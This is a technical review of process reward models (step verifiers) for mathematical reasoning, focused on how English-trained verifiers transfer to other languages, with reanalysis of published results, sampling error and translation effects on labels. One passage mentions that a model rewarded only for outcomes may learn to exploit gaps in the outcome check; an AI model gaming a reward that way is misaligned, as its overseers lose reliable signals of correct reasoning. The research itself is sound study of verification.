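# Transfer of process reward models across languages and into visual reasoning

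## Step verifiers and how their transfer is measured

A process reward model, or step verifier, is a language model that scores each step of a worked solution for how likely it is to be correct. Researchers use step verifiers mostly in mathematics, to choose among solutions written by another model, to guide that model as it writes, or to provide the reward when training it further. The best-known training sets consist of English problems in text form. A verifier trained on them transfers if it still works on other kinds of input, such as a solution in Swahili or a geometry problem whose key facts are in a diagram.

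The generator is the model that writes the solutions. The verifier is usually a separate model. Developers make it by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, called the backbone, to output scores instead of text. An outcome verifier (outcome reward model) gives one score to a whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Labels for single steps are much harder to get because there is no equally simple way to check them.

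### Why check the steps

The main argument for checking each step is that a solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It compared two models, in each case using an outcome verifier to choose among many samples. The model fine-tuned with rewards only for final answers got 16.6% of the answers wrong, and the one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 14.8% wrong. But among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4% of the first model's had at least one wrong step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. Annotators disagreed a good deal, so these step-error rates are rough.

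An outcome label marks any solution with a correct final answer as good, even if it contains an error, and such errors are more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics check solutions by open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

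Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons in *Let's Verify Step by Step* for preferring step labels to outcome labels. First, a step label locates the mistake, while an outcome label on a failed ten-step solution doesn't show which step went wrong. Second, they considered step labels safer, because a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit whatever the outcome check misses, whereas step rewards go to reasoning that people endorse. In a controlled comparison that used a large step verifier in place of human labellers, small verifiers trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every data size. The researchers left open how far this result holds outside mathematics.

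In practice, each kind of verifier can behave like the other. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome verifier's scores agreed more closely with step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though this may be peculiar to GSM8K. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that step verifiers can shift towards scoring outcomes. In four openly released step verifiers, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally holds the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

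### The loss and the labels

Suppose a solution has K steps. The verifier takes the problem and the solution up to step i and outputs a score r_i between 0 and 1. The label y_i is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. Training lowers the binary cross-entropy summed over the steps, as Weixuan Wang, Minghao Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, write it:

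$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

A step with a score of 0.9 adds −log 0.9, about 0.11, to the loss if it is correct and −log 0.1, about 2.30, if it is incorrect, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss for an outcome verifier is the same expression with one label and one score for the whole solution.

The labels can come from people, as in the dataset PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues had labellers read solutions that a GPT-4-based generator had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The labellers marked each step up to the first error as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covers cases such as a valid step that is subtly misleading. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the collection, labellers saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but that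 the best verifier at that point had rated highly, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. The training set is therefore far from a random sample of the generator's solutions.

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with an automatic method. It cuts a solution off at the step in question, has a model (the completer) finish it several times, and turns the number of completions that reach the known answer into a Monte Carlo label. If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, while the hard label, which needs only one success, is 1. With eight completions per step, the group labelled about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions. They also labelled 160 steps by hand as a check. Hard labels from four completions by a large completer matched 86% of the hand labels, but agreement fell with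 more completions, probably because a model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step.

A Monte Carlo label measures the chance that the completer will succeed from a given step, which depends on how good the completer is as well as on whether the step is correct. Peiyi Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger completers. By the same logic, a completer that is weak in Thai or misreads diagrams will fail from sound steps, causing them to be labeled incorrect. This is a problem for building training data this way in a new setting.

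Both datasets are in English, so Weixuan Wang and colleagues had to machine-translate them to train verifiers in other languages. Newer methods draw on other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, grounds its labels in Lean, a formal proof language, but still describes human annotators and sampled continuations as the main sources of step labels.

### Best-of-N selection and the choice of a solution score

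The most common test of a verifier is best-of-N selection. The generator produces N complete solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and researchers check whether the top-scoring solution has the right final answer. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer and needs no verifier. The upper limit is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right.

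Since a step verifier outputs one number per step, some rule has to turn these into a single score for the solution. The rule can decide the winner. Take two solutions of four steps each:

| Rule | A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | B: 0.7, 0.7, 0.75, 0.7 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.750 | 0.7125 | A |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.700 | B |
| Product | 0.219 | 0.257 | B |
| Last step | 0.900 | 0.700 | A |

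If the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, A's third step is probably wrong and B is the better choice. The average obscures this because A's other three steps have high scores. Weixuan Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the average in their multilingual work, while Peiyi Wang and colleagues use the minimum and Lightman and colleagues use the product.

The choice of aggregation rule hardly mattered for Lightman and colleagues. When they picked among 1,860 solutions per problem, the product gave 78.2% accuracy and the minimum 77.6%, though the product slightly penalizes long solutions. The choice mattered more for Zhang and colleagues. Their verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels did clearly better with the last-step score, while those trained on labels from humans or a language-model judge did better with the product or the minimum. This makes sense because a Monte Carlo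 verifier's last-step score already estimates whether the whole solution succeeds. A comparison between two studies can therefore reflect the aggregation rule as much as the verifiers.

### Guided search

In guided search, the verifier scores steps while the solution is still being generated. The standard form is beam search, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes as a loop: keep K partial solutions, extend them by one step to get N candidates, score the candidates, and keep the best K for the next round. Uesato and colleagues had already used a greedy version to produce training data, generating 96 candidates for each next step and keeping only the top one. In a recent variant from *GPRM* (2026), the generator writes eight full continuations at every step so that the verifier can score a step together with what follows from it, which requires extra computation.

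Scoring errors do more harm in search than in best-of-N, because a good partial solution discarded early is not recovered. Search results also depend on the generator. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that a search over several independent trees beat majority voting by 6.9 points with a one-billion-parameter Llama generator, but that the same search did worse with larger generators.

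### Error detection and two kinds of F1

ProcessBench tests verifiers on 3,400 fixed solutions by twelve models, so the results don't depend on a choice of generator. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. Three annotators had to agree, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation. The verifier's prediction is the first step whose score falls below a threshold, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets at 0.5.

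The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of erroneous solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and the share of correct solutions that it passes. The harmonic mean is low whenever either accuracy is low. One verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the erroneous ones. Its F1 was 7.7, whereas a plain average would have been 49.5.

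The image benchmark VisualProcessBench uses macro F1, which is not comparable with the ProcessBench score. Macro F1 treats every step as a separate item, computes an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the correct steps and another for the incorrect steps, and averages the two. Suppose 10 steps in 100 are wrong and a verifier marks every step correct. Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro F1 is about 0.47, the average of about 0.95 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones. On ProcessBench the same verifier would score 0, because it never finds an error.

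A verifier that does better on best-of-N can do worse at error detection. Zhang and colleagues trained one verifier on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and another on 264,000 with human labels. The Monte Carlo verifier scored slightly higher on best-of-8 (65.9% against 64.9%) but much lower on ProcessBench (40.1 against 56.5). Part of the reason is that best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a verifier can lose points for correctly marking down a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. Gadetsky and colleagues report a similar pattern for a verifier trained without any step labels or answer key. It averages about 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench, against 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter verifier that Zhang and colleagues released, yet the two are only half a point apart on best-of-8.

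### The transfer gap and what can distort it

The transfer gap is how much worse a verifier does on a new kind of input, such as another language or problems with images, than a verifier trained for that input, when both judge the same candidate solutions. It is a better measure of transfer than the raw drop in score. Suppose an English-trained verifier reaches 60% on best-of-N in English and 40% in Thai. If a verifier trained on Thai step labels reaches 42% on the same Thai candidates, the transfer gap is 2 points, and the other 18 points of the drop have some other cause. In a similar comparison, Weixuan Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one backbone on a single language, on English alone, or on seven languages together, then had the resulting verifiers choose among 64 solutions per problem from the same generators.

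A drop in best-of-N accuracy is often caused by the generator. Best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N multiplied by the verifier's success rate on problems with at least one correct candidate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, their 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 97.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. Pass@8 was 98.1% on GSM8K but only 49.3% on Minerva Math, so the generator had produced no correct candidate for about half of the Minerva problems. When there was at least one correct candidate, the verifier succeeded 99% of the time on GSM8K and 86% on Minerva Math, a decline of 13 points compared with 54.5 in the raw scores. Even these adjusted figures need care, because a random pick also does well when most of the candidates are right.

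The same dependence can hide differences between verifiers. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten verifiers on best-of-8, where the ceiling was 69.1%. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including some that differ widely on ProcessBench, so a small difference on best-of-N is weak evidence that a verifier has transferred well.

The backbone is harder to rule out as the cause of poor performance. Fine-tuning on step labels teaches a model to judge reasoning that it can already follow. If the backbone saw little Telugu in pretraining, or takes no images as input, a verifier built on it will probably do badly however good the labels are. The transfer gap may then be close to zero, because the verifier trained for Telugu fails as well. Testing on fixed solutions, as ProcessBench does, doesn't solve this problem, and its threshold adds another. If all scores fall in an unfamiliar language, the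 candidates may keep their ranking while an early, correct step drops below the threshold and is marked as the first error. A more direct check is to test whether the backbone can solve the problems or describe the diagram before verifier training, and then to repeat the comparison with a backbone that can.

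## English-trained verifiers on solutions in other languages

The first studies of reward transfer between languages used preference reward models, which score a response by how much people would like it. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Wu, Balashankar and colleagues applied reward models to languages other than the one they were trained on. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues studied how well English reward models transfer to other languages. Weixuan Wang and colleagues cite both as evidence that transfer is feasible, and credit Wu's group with the stronger finding that reward models from another language outperformed those trained on the target language. *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) reports that using reward models trained only on English to choose among sampled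 texts improved results across languages. Checking a step in a word problem probably takes more exact reading than judging whether people would like a response, so these results are only weak evidence of how well step verifiers transfer.

### English step labels against labels in the target language

To compare step verifiers trained in different languages, Wang and colleagues translated PRM800K and Math-Shepherd from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, keeping the number of steps the same in every version. The two datasets together hold about 849,000 training examples. The group then fine-tuned all the parameters of one backbone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, separately on each language. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes this backbone as a mathematics model that supports English and Chinese, so it was not specially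 prepared for the other five languages.

Each verifier chose among 64 solutions per problem. The solutions came from MetaMath-Mistral-7B (Mistral from here on), DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct (DeepSeek) and a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the MetaMath dataset (Llama). The problems came from MGSM, which has 250 GSM8K problems in each language, and MATH500, which has 500 competition problems that the group translated with Google Translate. The tests covered the seven training languages plus Japanese, Bengali, Telugu and Thai.

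The table gives the transfer gap in points, calculated from the per-language results. A negative number means the English verifier did better than the one trained on the target language.

| Language | MGSM, Mistral | MGSM, Llama | MGSM, DeepSeek | MATH500, Mistral | MATH500, Llama | MATH500, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
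| French | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Russian | −0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Chinese | −2.4 | 2.4 | −3.4 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 8.8 | 12.0 | 13.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Across the five languages other than Swahili, the English verifier averages 0.8 points higher than the languages' own verifiers on MGSM and 0.3 points higher on MATH500. In Swahili on MGSM, it falls well behind the Swahili verifier with every generator, reaching 27.2% against 36.0% with Mistral, 50.4% against 62.4% with Llama, and 18.4% against 32.0% with DeepSeek.

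With DeepSeek on MGSM, verifiers trained on the target language outperform the English verifier on average only because of Swahili. Across the seven training languages, the target-language verifiers average 80.5% and the English verifier averages 79.0%. Without Swahili, the English verifier is ahead, 89.1% to 88.6%.

The verifiers trained on target languages are an imperfect baseline because they learned from machine-translated text. A gap of zero in German means only that English step labels were as useful as the same labels after translation. A verifier trained on solutions originally written in German might beat both.

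### How much of the difference is sampling error

If a verifier's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n problems has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a score is 2.5 points for an accuracy of 80% on the 250 MGSM problems and 2.2 points for 45% on MATH500. If two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.4 times as large, or 3.6 points on MGSM and 3.1 on MATH500. But both verifiers choose solutions to the same problems, so their scores are not independent and the difference is more precise. If two verifiers got different results on 50 of the 500 MATH500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be √50/500, or 1.4 points. The largest gap on MATH500, 2.8 points for Russian, would then be two standard errors, and chance alone should produce about one gap of that size in 18 comparisons.

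The English results also hint at the noise. The English verifier and the "target-language" verifier for English should be the same model, and their scores agree in five of the six combinations of generator and benchmark. In the sixth, DeepSeek on MATH500, the scores are 63.0% and 62.4%, a difference Wang and colleagues don't explain. They explain the English verifier's small average lead on MATH500 with Mistral and Llama by saying that these generators saw mostly English in pretraining, but leads of 0.6 and 0.3 points are too small to need an explanation.

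The Swahili gap on MGSM is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if the scores are treated as independent, the gap is 2.1 standard errors with Mistral, 2.7 with Llama and 3.5 with DeepSeek. The three results share the same 250 problems and the same two verifiers, so they are weaker evidence than three separate replications. Still, a bad training run is an unlikely cause, because the English verifier does well in the other languages.

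### Why Swahili differs between the two benchmarks

On MATH500, the Swahili gap is close to zero with all three generators. The standard error of each difference is at most about 3 points, so a gap of 9 to 14 points would have shown up.

Low scores explain only part of this. All the Swahili results on MATH500 are between 25% and 30%, which leaves less room for verifiers to differ. But on MGSM, the English verifier reached only 58% to 81% of the Swahili verifier's accuracy, depending on the generator, and the same ratios on MATH500 would give gaps of about 5 to 12 points.

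A better explanation is that the two benchmarks require different amounts of language comprehension. In a grade-school word problem from MGSM, a verifier has to interpret the Swahili sentence to determine whether a step should add or subtract. Solutions to the competition problems in MATH500 contain more equations, which look the same in every language. Some of the raw scores fit this explanation. With DeepSeek and the English verifier, accuracy in English falls from 96.4% on MGSM to 62.4% on MATH500, as expected for harder problems, but accuracy in Swahili rises from 18.4% to 29.4%. With the Mistral generator, accuracy in Telugu also rises, from 7.6% to 22.0%. These scores depend on how well the generator handles the language as well as on the verifier, so they support the explanation without proving it.

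The gap may also have closed because the Swahili verifier got worse. It was trained partly on competition problems that NLLB had translated into Swahili, and tested on competition problems translated by a different system. If either system mistranslated the technical vocabulary, labels in Swahili would have lost much of their advantage. Pass@64 for each language would help show how much both verifiers were missing, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

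It is also unclear what the Swahili verifier learned from its labels. Its backbone was built for English and Chinese mathematics, and training on several hundred thousand worked solutions in Swahili may have mainly improved its Swahili. If so, further pretraining on ordinary Swahili text, followed by training on English step labels, could close much of the gap at lower cost. The experiments don't include that comparison.

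### Languages without any step labels

No verifier has been trained on Japanese, Bengali, Telugu or Thai, so nobody can calculate a transfer gap for these languages. English-trained verifiers can only be compared with majority voting and with a single answer from the generator.

Two of the published averages for these four languages are wrong. For the Mistral generator on MATH500, the paper gives the English verifier an average of 39.1%, but the four scores in that row (43.6, 31.4, 22.0 and 34.6) average 32.9%. The next row gives the seven-language verifier 39.4%, which should be 33.3%, as in another of the paper's tables. These errors make the drop from the training languages to the new ones look like 4 points when it is about 10. Three MGSM scores must also be wrong: 76.2% (Japanese, Mistral), 43.0% (Bengali, Mistral) and 85.0% (Chinese, DeepSeek). MGSM has 250 problems, so every score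 should be a multiple of 0.4.

With the corrected figures, the English verifier beats majority voting in the four new languages with every generator, by 4.5 to 10.4 points on MATH500 and by 2.4 to 11.2 points on MGSM. An English step verifier is therefore useful, at least on average, in languages for which it has no labels.

The final system's performance depends heavily on the generator. In Telugu on MGSM, the same English verifier reaches 7.6% with Mistral, 20.8% with Llama and 51.6% with DeepSeek, so the 7.6% mostly reflects Mistral rather than the verifier.

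Selection seems to have reduced accuracy only in Bengali. With the Llama generator on MGSM, a single Bengali answer is right 45.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the solution that the English verifier picks from 64. In the other ten languages, the verifier's pick is more accurate than the single answer, by 3.2 points in Telugu and by 9.6 to 24.0 points elsewhere. If the single answer and the 64 candidates came from the same distribution, the Bengali result would mean that the verifier did worse than a random choice.

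Wang and colleagues give no temperature or other decoding settings for either the single answers or the candidates, so there is no good reason to assume that both were generated with the same settings. If the single answer came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and the candidates from sampling at a higher temperature, the average candidate could easily be worse than the single answer. The majority voting results are consistent with this. Voting among Llama's candidates adds about 10 points over a single answer in the seven training languages but only 1 point in the four new ones, where it should also have helped if the candidates were as good as the single answers. The difference in Bengali is also only 14 problems out of 250, or about 1.3 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and it is the lowest of eleven such comparisons.

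Results from another verifier give stronger evidence that the English verifier selects poorly in Bengali. With the same generator, a verifier trained on seven languages, none of them Bengali, reached 48.0%, so the candidates very likely included correct solutions that the English verifier did not select.

### The matrix of training and test languages

English might be a good source language only because it resembles some of the others. To test this, Wang and colleagues evaluated each single-language verifier on all 11 languages, using MATH500 and the Llama generator. They found no clear sign that a shared script or a related language helps. The Russian verifier had the best score in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, none of which is Slavic or written in Cyrillic. In Swahili it beat the verifier trained on Swahili.

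The result rules out a large effect of language similarity on this benchmark, but a modest one could easily be missed. Each score in the matrix has a standard error of roughly 2 points, about as large as most of the differences between verifiers on MATH500. The Russian verifier may lead in five languages only because its training run turned out slightly better. MATH500 was also a poor choice for this test, because the one language with a clear transfer gap shows it on MGSM and not on MATH500. A similar matrix for MGSM would be more informative, especially if it included a second African language alongside Swahili or tested a verifier trained on Hindi step labels on Bengali.

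### Guided search in 55 languages

Wang and colleagues tested many verifiers in 11 languages. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, took the opposite approach and tested a few existing verifiers in up to 55. They considered MGSM too easy for this purpose, since recent general models already scored close to 90% on it, and built a harder benchmark called MCLM. It has four parts:

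| Part | Source | Languages | Problems per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-MATH100 | MATH500, translated by GPT-4o | 55 | about 100 |
| MT-AIME2024 | 2024 AIME, a US competition, translated by GPT-4o | 55 | 30 |
| M-IMO | International Mathematical Olympiad, official translations | 38 | 22–27 |
| M-MO | National and regional olympiads, mostly in the original language | 11 | 28–31 |

The generators were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Guided search used the 72-billion-parameter step verifier from the same family. At each of S steps, the generator writes c continuations and the verifier picks the best one. This is beam search that keeps only one partial solution. For comparison, a 72-billion-parameter outcome verifier chose among k complete solutions.

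To compare the methods fairly, Son and colleagues estimated the computation that each requires. With N_G parameters in the generator, N_V in the verifier, D tokens in a full solution and x tokens in a step, their formulas are:

$$\text{best-of-}k:\quad k\,(2N_G D+4N_V)$$

$$\text{guided search}:\quad S\,c\,(2N_G x+4N_V)$$

D is 921, the average measured length, and x is 128. For the smaller generator, choosing between two complete solutions takes about 6.10 trillion operations, and a search with three steps and three continuations per step takes 6.05 trillion. At the largest settings, choosing among complete solutions with k = 8 takes 24.4 trillion, and a search with five steps and eight continuations takes 26.9 trillion.

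The compute match is less exact than these figures suggest. The formula counts 2N_G for each token the generator writes but only 4N_V for each call to the verifier, however much text the verifier reads. At the usual rate of 2N_V per token, reading a 921-token solution with a 72-billion-parameter verifier would take about 133 trillion operations, compared with 0.29 trillion in the formula. This undercount favours large verifiers, which weakens the group's finding that the 72-billion-parameter step verifier did better than a 7-billion-parameter one at equal compute. The search may also have had too few tokens to finish its solutions, since three to five steps of 128 tokens allow only 384 to 640, well short of the average solution. Son and colleagues noticed that too few steps left solutions unfinished.

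In the 14 languages of MT-MATH100 on which the group tested guided search most fully, its average accuracy rose steadily with the computation budget. The outcome verifier still had higher average accuracy with the same estimated amount of computation. This result compares two ways of using a verifier as much as two kinds of verifier, because the step verifier was never used to choose among complete solutions.

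Son and colleagues also asked whether extra computation makes a model solve the same problems in every language. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among annotators, treating each language as an annotator that marks a problem as solved or unsolved:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here P̄ is the average share of language pairs that agree on a problem, and P̄_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model is tested in ten languages and solves half of all cases. On every problem, eight languages have one result and two have the other. Of the 45 pairs of languages, 29 agree, so P̄ is 0.644. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.144/0.5, or about 0.29. If all ten languages always agreed, kappa would be 1.

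For guided search, neither kappa nor the spread of accuracy between languages showed a clear trend as the budget grew. The search raised average accuracy without making the results more even. Because kappa describes the generator and verifier together, it can't show which of them causes the unevenness.

The clearest contrast with English comes from the outcome verifier on the AIME problems. In English, the smaller generator's accuracy rose from 16.7% with two candidates to 26.7% with four and 36.7% with eight. Averaged over all 55 languages, the gains from different numbers of candidates were hard to tell apart, and some were negative. On the easier MT-MATH100 problems, more candidates helped consistently. The paper's most prominent figures, a gain of 20 points in English and an average of 1.94 points in other languages, come from budget forcing, which makes a single model reason for longer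 and uses no verifier.

A rise from 16.7% to 36.7% on 30 problems means 11 correct answers instead of 5. The standard error of that difference is about 11 percentage points if the two scores are treated as independent. Averaging over 55 languages reduces some of the sampling noise, but every language has the same 30 problems, so the average doesn't provide 55 times as much evidence. The contrast between English and the other languages is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

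### Weak candidates or weak selection

Son and colleagues suggest that the outcome verifier helped so little in many languages because the generators had trouble producing good candidates in those languages. They don't report the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, so they don't test this explanation directly.

One of the paper's results makes this explanation less convincing for AIME. Without a verifier, the smaller generator averages 16.4% over the 55 languages, about the same as the 16.7% in English with two candidates. The average language apparently started close to English but then didn't improve as English did, so low starting accuracy isn't enough to explain the result. Weak candidates remain a possible explanation, because a generator can give equally good single answers in two languages but produce a smaller variety of correct ones in one of them.

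Other work does show that generators are weaker outside English. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 English problems and tested it on MATH500 in 11 languages. With one answer per problem, the model averaged 51.7% accuracy outside English, 27.5 points below its English accuracy, and 29.5% in the low-resource languages. The test used no verifier, so the whole shortfall comes from the generator.

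*Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to separate the two causes, although for an outcome verifier trained on eight languages. For MGSM, it gives pass@8 and the accuracy of the solution the verifier picked from eight candidates. Subtracting pass@8 from 100 gives the share of problems with no correct candidate, and subtracting the verifier's accuracy from pass@8 gives the share where it missed a correct one. All figures are percentages averaged over languages.

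| Generator | Pass@8 | Verifier's pick correct | No correct candidate | Correct candidate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 82.4 | 73.3 | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 76.2 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 84.3 | 76.4 | 15.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 81.3 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3 7B | 85.3 | 79.5 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.3 | 70.3 | 19.7 | 10.0 |

With every generator, more errors came from having no correct candidate than from the verifier passing over a correct one, usually about twice as many. Rajaee and colleagues also kept the same verifier but pooled candidate solutions to each problem from several languages. Pass@8 rose to between 88.8% and 96.8%, and the accuracy of the verifier's pick rose by 6.9 to 13.3 points. Most of the improvement came from the candidates, since the verifier was hardly better at choosing when a correct one existed. It succeeded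 on 88% to 93% of such problems before the change and 87% to 96% after.

This supports Son and colleagues' explanation for a verifier with training data in the languages it judges. An English verifier can lose much more at selection, as Wang and colleagues' Swahili results show. Pass@64 must be at least as high as the best verifier's accuracy, so for DeepSeek in Swahili on MGSM it is at least 32.0%, assuming that both verifiers chose from the same candidates. The English verifier reached 18.4%, so it succeeded on at most 58% of the problems with a correct candidate. In English, it succeeded on at least 96% of such problems. Better Swahili solutions would raise the final score, but a verifier that fails this often would still miss many correct ones.

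*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026), which studies programs that check final answers, also concludes that better selection among candidate solutions could recover much of the gap between languages on MGSM. How much of the gap comes from weak candidates and how much from poor selection evidently depends on the selection method as well as the language. For an English step verifier, weak candidates are probably the main limit in languages such as German and Chinese, where labels in the target language bring no gain. On Swahili word problems, both the candidates and the verifier fall short.

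### The language in which models reason

All these comparisons depend on each solution being in the same language as its problem, but generators often switch languages. Yang and colleagues told their models to answer in the language of the question, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B used another language in 22.6% of its responses, averaged over 11 languages and four benchmarks. That fell to 9.5% after reinforcement learning that included a reward for using the right language. Wang and colleagues don't report which language their generators wrote in. If many of the solutions were in English, the English verifier had an easier task than the benchmark's name implies, and some of the near-zero gaps in the table overstate how well it verifies solutions in other languages.

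Newer reasoning models switch languages even more. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) gave Turkish and Portuguese problems to current models with extended reasoning turned on, and found that nearly all of the reasoning was in English or a mixture of languages. The paper mainly studies a different kind of checker, a general language model that reads a whole solution and judges its reasoning. Three of these judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of 720 solutions with correct answers. When the researchers changed one number in the middle of the reasoning, the same judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92%. When the researchers changed only the final answer, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%.

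On 30 AIME problems given in English, Turkish and Portuguese, acceptance rates for the Turkish and Portuguese versions were at most 6.3 points below those for English. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the judges also missed the altered step in English and the reasoning on the translated problems was mostly in English. Language had an inconsistent effect on acceptance where Taşaltı and colleagues could compare correct solutions written in different languages. The effect stayed within 3 points for the Qwen3.5 base models, but reached 13 points in favour of English for one older generator on Turkish olympiad problems. When a model reasons in English about a Turkish problem, an English-trained verifier can process the steps without any transfer, but it must still interpret the Turkish question to assess whether the first step set the problem up correctly.

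## Training one verifier on several languages

On Swahili word problems, step labels in the target language worked clearly better than English ones. Training a separate verifier for each such language would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a single verifier on all seven of their training languages. Their paper, *Demystifying Multilingual Reasoning in Process Reward Modeling* (2025), still seems to be the main study of a multilingual step verifier.

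### The recipe

Wang and colleagues used the same data as for their single-language verifiers, which consists of English examples with step labels and NLLB's translations of them into six languages. Each version has 404,000 examples from PRM800K and 445,000 from Math-Shepherd, with a little over six steps per example on average. Since the number of steps is the same in every version, each translated step takes the label of the matching English step.

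The group then fine-tuned the same backbone on the seven versions together, with the same loss and scoring rule as before. Training ran for two epochs (passes through the data), with eight examples per update and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

However, the seven-language verifier may have had more training than the English one. The seven versions together contain about 5.9 million examples, and Wang and colleagues don't state whether the verifier saw all of them or only as many as the English verifier did. They mention holding the total fixed in a later experiment, which suggests they didn't do so here. If so, the seven-language verifier had seven times as much training as the English one, and some of its advantage could come from the extra training rather than the extra languages.

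### What translation can do to a step label

Whether a step is correct depends on the question and the steps before it, so a mistranslation in any of these can make its label wrong. Suppose a watermelon costs $15 and, in the English question, an orange costs 5 less. The step "the orange costs 15 − 5 = 10" is correct. If "5 less" is mistranslated as "5 times less", the same step is wrong but keeps its "correct" label, and the verifier learns to accept subtraction where the question requires division.

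*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports this mistranslation in the German version of MGSM. In another German question, "round" had become "round up", and a question about how many girls are not in the scouts was missing the "not". The expected answers still matched the English originals. Professional translators made these errors in only 250 short questions, so NLLB very probably made similar ones in the roughly 5 million steps it translated into each language.

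Competition problems are also hard to translate because of their notation and technical terms. For *PluraMath*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) translated 500 problems into each of 18 languages with systems such as DeepL and Gemini, then had native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science correct the results. The reviewers found LaTeX commands (the markup used for formulas) that the systems had translated, wrong mathematical terms, grammatical errors, and invented or untranslated words. They revised fewer than 10 of the 500 problems in Hindi, 14 in Ukrainian, 173 in Czech, 427 in Polish, and all 500 in Uzbek and Kazakh.

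Those counts include corrections of grammar and style that would not affect a step label, and some reviewers may have been stricter than others. None of the 18 languages is among those Wang and colleagues used, and none of the drafts came from NLLB. The counts therefore can't give an error rate for the translated step labels, but they show how much translation quality can vary between languages.

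The harm also depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose translation makes a share ε of the labels wrong, whatever the step contains, and p is the probability that a step is really correct. Training then pushes the verifier's score r towards

$$r=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, a step with p = 0.9 gets a score of 0.86 and a step with p = 0.2 gets 0.23. The scores move towards the middle but stay in the same order, and so do the averages that Wang and colleagues use to rank solutions. Random errors are therefore fairly mild and mostly make the training data less efficient. Systematic errors are worse because more data reinforces them. If NLLB regularly turned "5 less" into "5 times less" in one language, the verifier would learn to misread that phrase.

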